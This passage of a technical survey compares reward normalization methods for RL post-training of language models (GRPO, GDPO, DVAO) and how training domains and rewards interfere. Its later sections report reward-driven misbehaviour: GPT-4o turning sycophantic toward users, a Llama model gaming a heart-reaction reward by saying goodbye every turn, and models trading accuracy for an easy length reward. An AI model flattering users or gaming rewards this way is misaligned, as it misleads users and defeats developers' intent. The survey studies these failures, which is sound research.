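If the responses come from the current policy, the expected update depends only on the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers. This gap is 1 in both domains under Dr. GRPO and 2.2 in both under batch normalization, but under GRPO it is 2 for mathematics and 3.3 for code. Batch normalization therefore gives the domains the same relative weight as Dr. GRPO does. However, it also leaves an average advantage of +0.44 for mathematics answers and −0.44 for programs, which adds noise and can bias training on samples from earlier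 policies.

For a prompt with pass rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups of responses, the expected updates are

Dr. GRPO: ∇p

GRPO: ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 · arcsin √p)

Dr. GRPO raises the average pass rate, while GRPO raises the average of a function of the pass rate that is steep near 0 and near 1. Under GRPO, improving a prompt's pass rate from 1 to 2 percent, or from 98 to 99 percent, counts about four times as much as improving it from 50 to 51 percent.

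Very hard prompts don't dominate despite the extra weight, because most of their responses are wrong and get small advantages. The average size of an advantage is 2p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO and 2√(p(1 − p)) under GRPO. In the example, the average for mathematics is 2.8 times that for code under Dr. GRPO but only 1.7 times under GRPO, so GRPO's division brings the two domains closer together.

GRPO also weights rare successes heavily. If one response out of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.9, and any quirk of wording in it is reinforced as strongly as the reasoning that solved the problem. At a pass rate of 1 percent, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and those groups have no effect on the policy.

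### Reweighting by domain

GRPO doesn't correct for how many prompts come from each domain. *QoQ-Med* (2025), which introduces a model for several kinds of clinical data, notes that frequent domains therefore keep a disproportionate influence. Its method groups the questions within each domain by their pattern of rewards, then rescales the rewards so that rare and difficult questions count for more. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) uses two simpler weights, one that increases as a domain becomes rarer and one that increases as a prompt's average reward falls.

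*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) adjusts each domain's weight according to its current reward and recent improvement. It also corrects for prompts that a filter removes before the update. If the filter removes 75 percent of a domain's prompts, the sampler raises that domain's sampling weight fourfold, and no correction can exceed fivefold. Without this correction, a domain could lose influence just because the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds at it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) mentions another option, a separate limit for each domain on how far the policy may move.

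Such balancing helped only a little in a comparison by Yu and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, then averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. Plain GRPO scored 51.40 and Multi-Task GRPO scored 52.97. For both, the standard deviation between random seeds was more than 1 point. Two methods that modify the gradients scored 52.57 and 53.41.

### Meta's measurements of unequal gradients

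These methods assume that the imbalance comes from how often a domain appears, how hard it is or how fast it improves. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) at Meta examined the gradients directly in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion on mixtures of tasks. The first mixture combined contest programming, financial questions about tables and text, the standard MATH problem set, and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The second contained only mathematics: simple arithmetic, MATH and the harder DeepScaleR set.

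The researchers sampled each task with equal probability and used the same reward for all of them. A badly formatted answer earned 0, a well-formatted wrong one 0.1, and a correct one 1. GRPO then normalized the rewards within each prompt. As a result, neither the sampling nor the reward scale could favor one task over another.

Sampling noise makes a gradient look larger than it is, so the researchers split each batch in two, computed a gradient from each half and took the dot product of the two gradients. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out, and the dot product is an unbiased estimate of the gradient's squared length. To save computation, they did this only for the model's last attention block.

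In the 7-billion-parameter model, code's squared gradient was up to 15 times as large as MATH's, and arithmetic's was up to 33 times as large as those of the other mathematics tasks. The gradients were therefore up to about 3.9 and 5.7 times as long, respectively. Because the update averages the tasks' gradients, arithmetic in effect trained with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high as the other mathematics tasks'.

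Code had among the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest gains in its mixture after the halfway point, so their larger gradients do not seem to reflect the model having more to learn from them. The researchers also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, with a minimum of 10 percent for each task. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient | Mathematics only, equal sampling | Mathematics only, by gradient |
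|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

Sampling by gradient lowered the average in five of the six comparisons, though some of the differences are small. The researchers claim only that gradient size is a poor guide to how much a model can improve on a task, not that the method is always worse.

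Advantage, average reward and prompt length did not explain the imbalance in gradients. Within a task, larger advantages came with larger gradients, but at the same average advantage the financial questions had much larger gradients than MATH. Average reward showed no consistent pattern across tasks. The financial prompts were the longest, at 1,162 tokens on average, and often had large gradients, but arithmetic had the largest gradients in its mixture and the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens.

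Wu and colleagues conclude that inherent differences between tasks are the cause. One possible difference, which they did not test, is how similar a task's prompts are to each other. A task's gradient is an average over its prompts, so gradients that point in the same direction add up, while those in unrelated directions largely cancel. If each prompt's gradient has length 1 and the average cosine similarity between these gradients is c, the squared length of the average over many prompts is close to c. A uniform task with c = 0.33 would then have a squared gradient length 33 times that of a varied task with c = 0.01. Arithmetic problems resemble each other more than competition problems do, which would fit this explanation.

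The study shows that normalizing rewards does not equalize updates across domains. PopArt would not have equalized them either, because it rescales returns but does not change the gradient of the log-probability. Equalizing updates would require measuring and rescaling each domain's gradient. The study provides less evidence of the harm the imbalance does, since the researchers did not train a model with equalized gradients. The last attention block also may not represent the rest of the network.

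An experiment on whether reward scale affects how behaviors spread across domains would also have to track gradient size, because domains with equal reward scales can still change the shared weights by different amounts.

### Which domains help each other

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Rewards were 0 or 1, except in one puzzle set that gave partial credit. The table shows average accuracy (%) in each domain.

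| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| Mathematics | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 |

Mathematics and puzzle training each improved performance in the other domain. But adding mathematics data to puzzle training lowered the puzzle score from 61.98 to 49.78. Neither kind of data did much harm to the code score alone, but together they lowered it by more than 22 points. Training on all three domains gave the best overall average, 56.57, although the puzzle score was still only 49.73.

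Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Domains Interact* that mathematics benefits from almost any training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 25.7 points after mathematics training, 24.2 after logic, 20.8 after science and 18.2 after puzzles. They suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics before reinforcement learning, so almost any practice brings the skill out. By contrast, accuracy on a logic test rose by 76.6 points after logic training but only 3.6 to 12.8 after training in the other domains.

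The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues also trained models on several domains in sequence and compared them with a model trained on a mixture. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.76 | 38.28 | 88.14 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.00 | 36.67 | 87.31 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.24 | 26.97 | 63.80 |
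| All three mixed | 80.44 | 40.00 | 95.37 |

Forgetting alone can't explain the results of the bad order, because logic came last and still scored 24 points lower than when the model trained only on logic. With only two domains, training on science and then mathematics lowered the science score from 38.3 to 25.4 percent, while the reverse order raised it to 40.8. Logic scores fell when science came either before or after logic, but rose when the researchers mixed the two.

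### Mixing domains or merging specialists

A developer can avoid mixed training by training a specialist for each domain and then merging them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. All runs started from the same fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. Mixed training averaged 61.2 percent across nine benchmarks, while a student model distilled from the five specialists averaged 61.6 percent. Mixed training used 58.3 percent as many GPU hours.

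Merging the specialists' weights directly worked nearly as well when done with TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves disagreements about sign before combining the rest. TIES reached 61.0 percent, while plain averaging reached 53.7 percent. The paper concludes that domains interfere little with each other.

Yu and colleagues found a larger drop in performance from mixing domains. When they trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, the mixed-domain model averaged 52.66, while separate single-domain models averaged 55.53. The mixed model scored 5.4 points lower on tool use, 4.9 lower on code and 4.1 lower on mathematics, but science and safety scores barely changed. Each single-domain model spends every training step on one domain, so extra practice could account for some of the difference.

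They also explain how interference can go unnoticed in an average. The dot products between different prompts' gradients summed to nearly zero because sizable helpful and harmful parts canceled. Their method sorts segments of reasoning into helpful and harmful pairs and trains the model to strengthen the helpful ones. It raised the average score to 56.58, above the single-domain models.

### Why reinforcement learning interferes less than fine-tuning

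Supervised fine-tuning on one domain usually lowers performance in other domains more than reinforcement learning does. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic or code. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in the trained domain by 4.0 points on average and lowered it in the others by 5.1. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy by 6.8 points in the trained domain and by 2.3 in the others. When the researchers trained on all four domains in sequence, fine-tuning cut the logic score from 31.0 to 9.0 percent, while GRPO raised it to 43.0.

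The weight changes also differed in size, with an average length of about 0.03 under GRPO and 7.4 under fine-tuning. Changes for different domains were almost perpendicular under GRPO, with a cosine similarity of around 0.00001. Under fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.1 or more.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the baseline. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so any component that all the responses' gradients share cancels out of the update. In their experiments, PPO normalized advantages over a whole batch, which removes only what the whole batch has in common. When they trained specialists separately and added up the weight changes, the combined model kept 94.2 percent of the specialists' performance with GRPO and 92.9 percent with PPO. The difference fits the theory but is small. Each batch also came from a single domain, so the comparison doesn't show how batch normalization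 behaves in a mixed batch.

The paper's upper limit on the interference between two tasks is the variation in the responses' gradients within a group for one task, multiplied by the same measure for the other. The proof depends on dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the average squared advantage exactly 1. Without that division, the limit would also depend on each task's reward scale, and making one task's rewards ten times as large would make the limit ten times as high. This links reward scale to interference in theory, but a higher limit doesn't prove that more interference occurs.

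The comparison with fine-tuning has other weaknesses. The researchers used different data for the two methods, training on other models' answers for fine-tuning. They also set the learning rate about three times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included an intermediate case, fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers. For mathematics, the weights moved by 6.5 under ordinary fine-tuning, 2.36 under fine-tuning on the model's own answers, and 0.78 under reinforcement learning. The source of the data therefore seems to explain much of the difference, but not all of it.

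Another part of their explanation is that reinforcement learning slows down as the model succeeds. They prove that the average size of an advantage, before any division, can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards. That standard deviation is small when nearly every answer is correct, so reinforcement learning changes the model little, whereas fine-tuning keeps pushing the model towards the example answers.

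Ren and colleagues also merged pairs of specialists built on Llama-3.1-8B. With TIES, the fine-tuned specialists lost 19 percent of their performance on average, and those trained with GRPO lost 7.1 percent. Losses on logic puzzles were much larger, at 24 percent even with GRPO. Random weight changes of the same size did little harm to either kind of model, but moving the fine-tuned models' weights towards another task did noticeable harm, which suggests a conflict between tasks and not just sensitivity to any disturbance.

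Zhu and colleagues found an exception with logic games such as Sudoku and mazes. Merging a games specialist with a mathematics specialist lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.0 percent and games accuracy by 6.0 percent. Merging the games specialist with a code specialist lowered code accuracy by 3.3 percent and games accuracy by 4.9 percent. In a two-dimensional plot, the gradients for games also overlapped with those for mathematics and code. The researchers suggest using such plots to decide which tasks to train separately, though a two-dimensional plot is only a rough guide.

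### Habits that accuracy doesn't detect

Nearly perpendicular updates might seem to rule out the spread of habits between domains, but they don't. Let g_A be the gradient from one domain's rewards, g_B the gradient from another's, and h_B the direction that makes some habit more common in the second domain. A small step along g_A has these effects:

change in reward in B ∝ g_A · g_B

change in the habit in B ∝ g_A · h_B

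Suppose g_A is (1, 0, 1), g_B is (0, 1, 0) and h_B is (0, 0, 1). Then g_A · g_B is 0 and g_A · h_B is 1, so the habit spreads to the second domain without affecting the reward there. This can happen whenever the second domain's checker ignores the habit, and measuring accuracy would not reveal the spread.

Some of these experiments contain evidence about format. After training on code alone, Li and colleagues' base model scored lower on most other tasks. The researchers concluded from its outputs that the rigid structure of code data had made its answers inconsistent in format, so the grader couldn't always extract them. This looks like a style spreading from code to mathematics, but they don't report how many answers were badly formatted. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B mostly improved on other tasks after the same training.

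The researchers also tested how much the results depended on the template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. After training on one set of logic puzzles, the base model's score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 64.8 to 51.8 percent. With a different template, the trained model scored 64.4 percent, so at least part of the apparent loss of programming skill came from the template. The effect was even larger for the instruction-following model, which after puzzle training solved 73.2 percent of the problems on a mathematics test with the training template and 1.8 percent with another. The sharp fall in code scores after mixed mathematics and puzzle training might have a similar cause, but the researchers did not test that mixture with other templates.

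*To Mix or To Merge* measured how well models could judge their own written reasoning, which training didn't directly reward. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning and between 77.0 and 91.1 for the five single-domain specialists. After mixed training it was 58.1, even though the mixed model solved about as many problems as the merged models. On instruction-following tasks, the score fell from 72.3 to 27.5 with mixed training, while the lowest specialist scored 61.6. None of the specialists had this weakness, so the mixed model can't simply have inherited it from one of them. Longer training may have contributed, since the mixed run lasted 1,000 steps and each specialist's run lasted 400.

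## Several rewards blended on the same prompt

In most of the reasoning experiments, a response earned a single reward for a correct answer. Developers often want several qualities in one response, such as a correct answer, a required format and a length under some limit. They score each quality separately and add the scores, so the scales can be mismatched within a single prompt. Subtracting the prompt's mean or normalizing by domain can't correct this mismatch, because both work on the total score.

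For example, suppose a model that calls software tools earns 1 for a well-formatted response and 0 for a badly formatted one, plus 3 for a correct call and −3 for a wrong one. The table shows four responses to the same prompt. It uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.

| Response | Format | Correctness | Total | Total normalized (GRPO) | Each reward normalized, then added |
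|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1 | 3 | 4 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 0 | 3 | 3 | +0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 1 | −3 | −2 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Under GRPO, a correct call raises the advantage by 1.71 and a good format raises it by 0.29. Correctness counts six times as much as format, as it did in the raw rewards. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that the rewards that vary most can dominate a sum of rewards even when developers give the others substantial weights.

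*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when one reward tends to rise as another falls, they nearly cancel in the total, so its standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies noise.

### How GDPO separates the rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, starts with an example of two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, because it divides by the standard deviation, which doubles along with the gap. Training therefore reinforces the better response equally whether it met one goal or both.

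GDPO applies GRPO's formula to each reward separately, then adds the resulting advantages:

A = A_1 + … + A_n

If the two responses have totals of 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, so their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are −1.41 and +1.41 if the totals are 0 and 2, because both rewards differ. In the tool-calling example, format and correctness now count equally.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can tell responses apart when their totals are equal, but in their example this is true only if the developer gives the two rewards different weights. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so the normalized advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero when weighted equally.

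As a last step, GDPO subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages in each group already sum to zero, so this only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. The step keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards, without changing the balance between rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

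### The tool-calling test

The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
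| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3B, before training | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the model learned to call tools but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the difference in scale between the format and correctness rewards may also have contributed. When every response in a group makes an equally good tool call, only the format reward varies, and the division scales up that small gap to match those in other groups. Without the division, the gap stays at 1, while correctness gaps in other groups can reach 6.

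Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit for format on a newer version of the same benchmark. GDPO raised correct formatting from 81.01 to 97.11 percent on the 1.5B model and from 88.76 to 96.57 percent on the 3B model, and accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. In *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested a 7B model, GDPO had higher accuracy than training on the summed rewards (60.13 against 58.38 percent) but worse formatting (68.12 against 76.42 percent).

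None of these tests isolates the effect of scale, because GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. Researchers could isolate it by shrinking the correctness reward's range to 0 to 1 and training with GRPO again.

### Why an easy reward can win at any weight

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics test, the two rewards had the same range. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training still favored the length reward. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness later recovered further under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

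The researchers then tried to protect correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on the length reward. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit on AIME, a competition mathematics test. The rate moved by at most 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 points under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model exceed the limit more often.

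The AIME results suggest why. GRPO training cut the share of overlong responses from 85.6 to 2.1 percent, while accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent. Per problem, the model gained about 0.84 in length reward and lost about 0.05 in correctness. Together, these changes increase a weighted sum of the two rewards unless the weight on length is below about 0.06, far below the smallest weight tested. This estimate is rough because it uses test results rather than training rewards, but the model may have been doing what the sum rewarded.

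A better remedy was to give the length reward only to correct answers:

length reward = 1 if the response is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise

A short wrong answer previously earned as much as a long correct one, but it earns nothing with the conditional reward. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME results in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
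|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The conditional reward raised accuracy under both methods but also led to more overlong responses. It made the weights work as intended, in that lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

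### Rare and noisy rewards

The range of a reward sometimes carries useful information, which GDPO discards. Suppose a reward model scores the tone of four responses between 0.49 and 0.51, and most of that variation is noise. The tone score hardly matters when it is added to a correctness reward of 0 or 1, but it counts as much as correctness after GDPO's normalization. Jiang and colleagues prove that a small change in a reward affects the advantage in inverse proportion to that reward's standard deviation within the group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward, where the minimum error in the estimated update grows as the reward's variance shrinks.

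Jiang and colleagues also report a severe failure of GDPO in experiments that trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with a length limit and equal weights.

| Method | Accuracy, 4B (%) | Accuracy, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.78 | 33.31 |
| Summed rewards | 38.99 | 46.26 |
| Each reward normalized, no batch-wide step | 38.75 | 45.42 |
| GDPO | 13.41 | 14.69 |
| DVAO | 42.19 | 47.49 |

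GDPO kept almost every response within the limit but left both models less accurate than before training. Normalizing each reward can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the version without the batch-wide step did almost as well as summing the rewards. The batch-wide step may have made the updates too large in this setup, although Liu and colleagues found it made training more stable. Zheng and colleagues found a much smaller drop in accuracy. After 50 steps, their GDPO models were 0.8 to 1.4 points less accurate than their GRPO models and exceeded the length limit less often.

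DVAO, Jiang and colleagues' own method, multiplies each normalized reward by its standard deviation. This undoes the normalization. The standard deviations cancel, leaving

DVAO advantage = (total − mean total) / (sum of the weighted standard deviations)

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it gives the rewards the same relative influence as adding them would. The only difference is that DVAO divides by a larger number whenever the rewards are not perfectly correlated. This works well when both rewards already run from 0 to 1, but a reward with ten times the scale of another would still have ten times the influence.

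GDPO does not fully equalize the rewards either. If every response in a group earns the same format reward, that reward has no effect in that group. Zheng and colleagues show that a reward's sum of squared advantages over a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. If correctness varies in 80 percent of groups and format in 20 percent, the sum for correctness is four times as large. In their mathematics runs, the sum for the length reward was 31 to 46 percent of the sum for correctness at step 40. It fell below 4 percent late in training, when nearly every response met the length limit.

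The correction multiplies the rarer reward by the square root of the ratio, which is 2 in this example, up to a maximum of 5. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it brought 99 percent of responses within the length limit after 50 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO, but accuracy at step 50 was 1.5 points lower than GDPO's. A milder version that strengthened only positive advantages took 56 steps and was 0.9 points more accurate than GDPO. Giving a rare reward more influence is therefore useful only if the developer wants more of what that reward measures.

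### Assigning each reward to the relevant tokens

All these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. If a model writes a correct tool call but forgets a required tag, the penalty for the missing tag also discourages the correct call. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) keeps GDPO's separate advantages but concentrates each one on the part of the response it concerns.

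To find that part, they use the information behind each reward, such as the required format, an error message or a reference answer. They run the model over its finished response twice, once with the information behind all the rewards in the prompt and once with the information for one reward removed. Then they measure how much the model's next-token probabilities differ at each position. A token's weight for that reward is

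weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (difference at this token / average difference in the response)

A token with three times the average difference gets a weight of 2, and one with no difference gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward keeps its total influence on the response.

In tool calling, the format reward depends on a few tags, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned them much faster with this method. After 10 steps, it used the correct format in 97 percent of test cases, compared with 2 percent with GDPO and 4 percent with GRPO. By the end of training, accuracy was close to GDPO's. The method still brought gains when prompts had more rewards. On IFBench, which tests instructions not seen in training, accuracy was 2.4 and 3.2 points higher than GDPO's for the two models tested. The placement of the credit mattered, since the gain over GDPO disappeared when Zhai and colleagues shuffled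 the weights within each response in a database task.

This could reduce one source of unwanted habits by roughly halving the reinforcement that irrelevant quirks get when a response succeeds. But it wouldn't help when the reward itself favors the quirk, as OpenAI's Nerdy reward favored goblins. It also requires information that developers can write down, which rules out response length. The researchers have not tested it with rewards that a language model assigns.

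### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

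OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A reward can lose influence in this way even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and the new reward adds 1.5. The total now favors flattery by half a point, and subtracting a baseline doesn't change that. Normalizing the total by its standard deviation would weaken the primary reward further. If the new reward varies as much as the primary reward and is uncorrelated with it, the standard deviation of the total rises by a factor of 1.41, so the primary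 reward's effect on the advantage falls by about 29 percent.

OpenAI writes that the relative weighting of rewards shapes a model's behavior, but it did not publish the weights it used before or after the change. It did not describe the primary reward, how it combined the scores, or which prompts carried the new reward. It reports no run without the new reward, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that OpenAI explained why it decided to launch better than it explained where the sycophancy came from, and that it never promised to stop using binary feedback as a reward.

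The episode is plausible evidence that one reward can outweigh another. It provides little evidence about whether behaviors spread between domains, because the new reward may have applied to every kind of prompt on which the model became sycophantic.

### Meta's reward for heart reactions

Meta published the reward weights in a similar case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying only the weight on the heart prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

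| Weight on heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the reward model's training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The model trained with the largest weight on this reward sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at the smaller weight and 16 percent at the larger one.

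This comes unusually close to testing the scale link. Each reward had its own prompts, and therefore its own domain, and the researchers varied the weight of only one reward. If the weight multiplies the updates from that domain, as in Meta's Perfect Blend, raising it has much the same effect as scaling up that domain's rewards. The habit became more common as the weight increased, though tripling the weight did not triple the increase.

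However, the heart reward's prompts came from the same chatbot's traffic as the test prompts. Han and colleagues counted "bye" across all replies and gave no separate count for the kinds of prompt that never carried the heart reward. The increase may therefore have come entirely from conversations like those that carried the reward. A separate count for coding or mathematics questions would show whether the goodbyes had spread, and whether they spread further at the larger weight.

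### Applying these methods to separate domains

If each prompt has only one reward, GDPO is GRPO followed by division by a single number for the whole batch. It therefore adds no protection against a chat reward with a larger scale than the code reward, because GRPO already removes that difference within each prompt.

GDPO can create an imbalance between domains that use different numbers of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated and all of them vary, the typical size of the summed advantage grows with the square root of the number of rewards. A domain with four rewards per response would then have advantages about twice as large as those in a domain with one. GDPO's batch-wide normalization preserves this ratio, so a developer would also have to normalize the sums separately for each domain to remove the imbalance.

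Normalizing each reward can also strengthen a habit the developer wants to limit. Suppose prompts with a playful personality carry a quality reward with a standard deviation of 2 and a personality reward with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a plain sum, personality has a tenth of the influence of quality. GDPO would give them equal influence within each group where both vary. If the personality reward favored goblins, the model would learn to mention them faster than it would with the plain sum.

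Han and colleagues suggest making the heart reward conditional, so that only replies with a high helpfulness score receive it. This should stop the model from saying goodbye when the user wants to continue. The same condition on a personality reward would keep playfulness from replacing a good answer, but it would not discourage goblins in answers that are already good. The condition also needs both scores for the same response, so a developer can't use it to make a chat reward depend on how well the model codes in other responses.

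None of these methods confines what the model learns to the prompts that carried the reward, because all prompts share the same weights. In Kim and Choi's experiments, hidden animal preferences spread even though training normalized the rewards within each group. The GDPO experiments measured accuracy, format and length on the tasks the models had trained for, so they don't show whether a format learned for tool calls would also appear in ordinary conversation.
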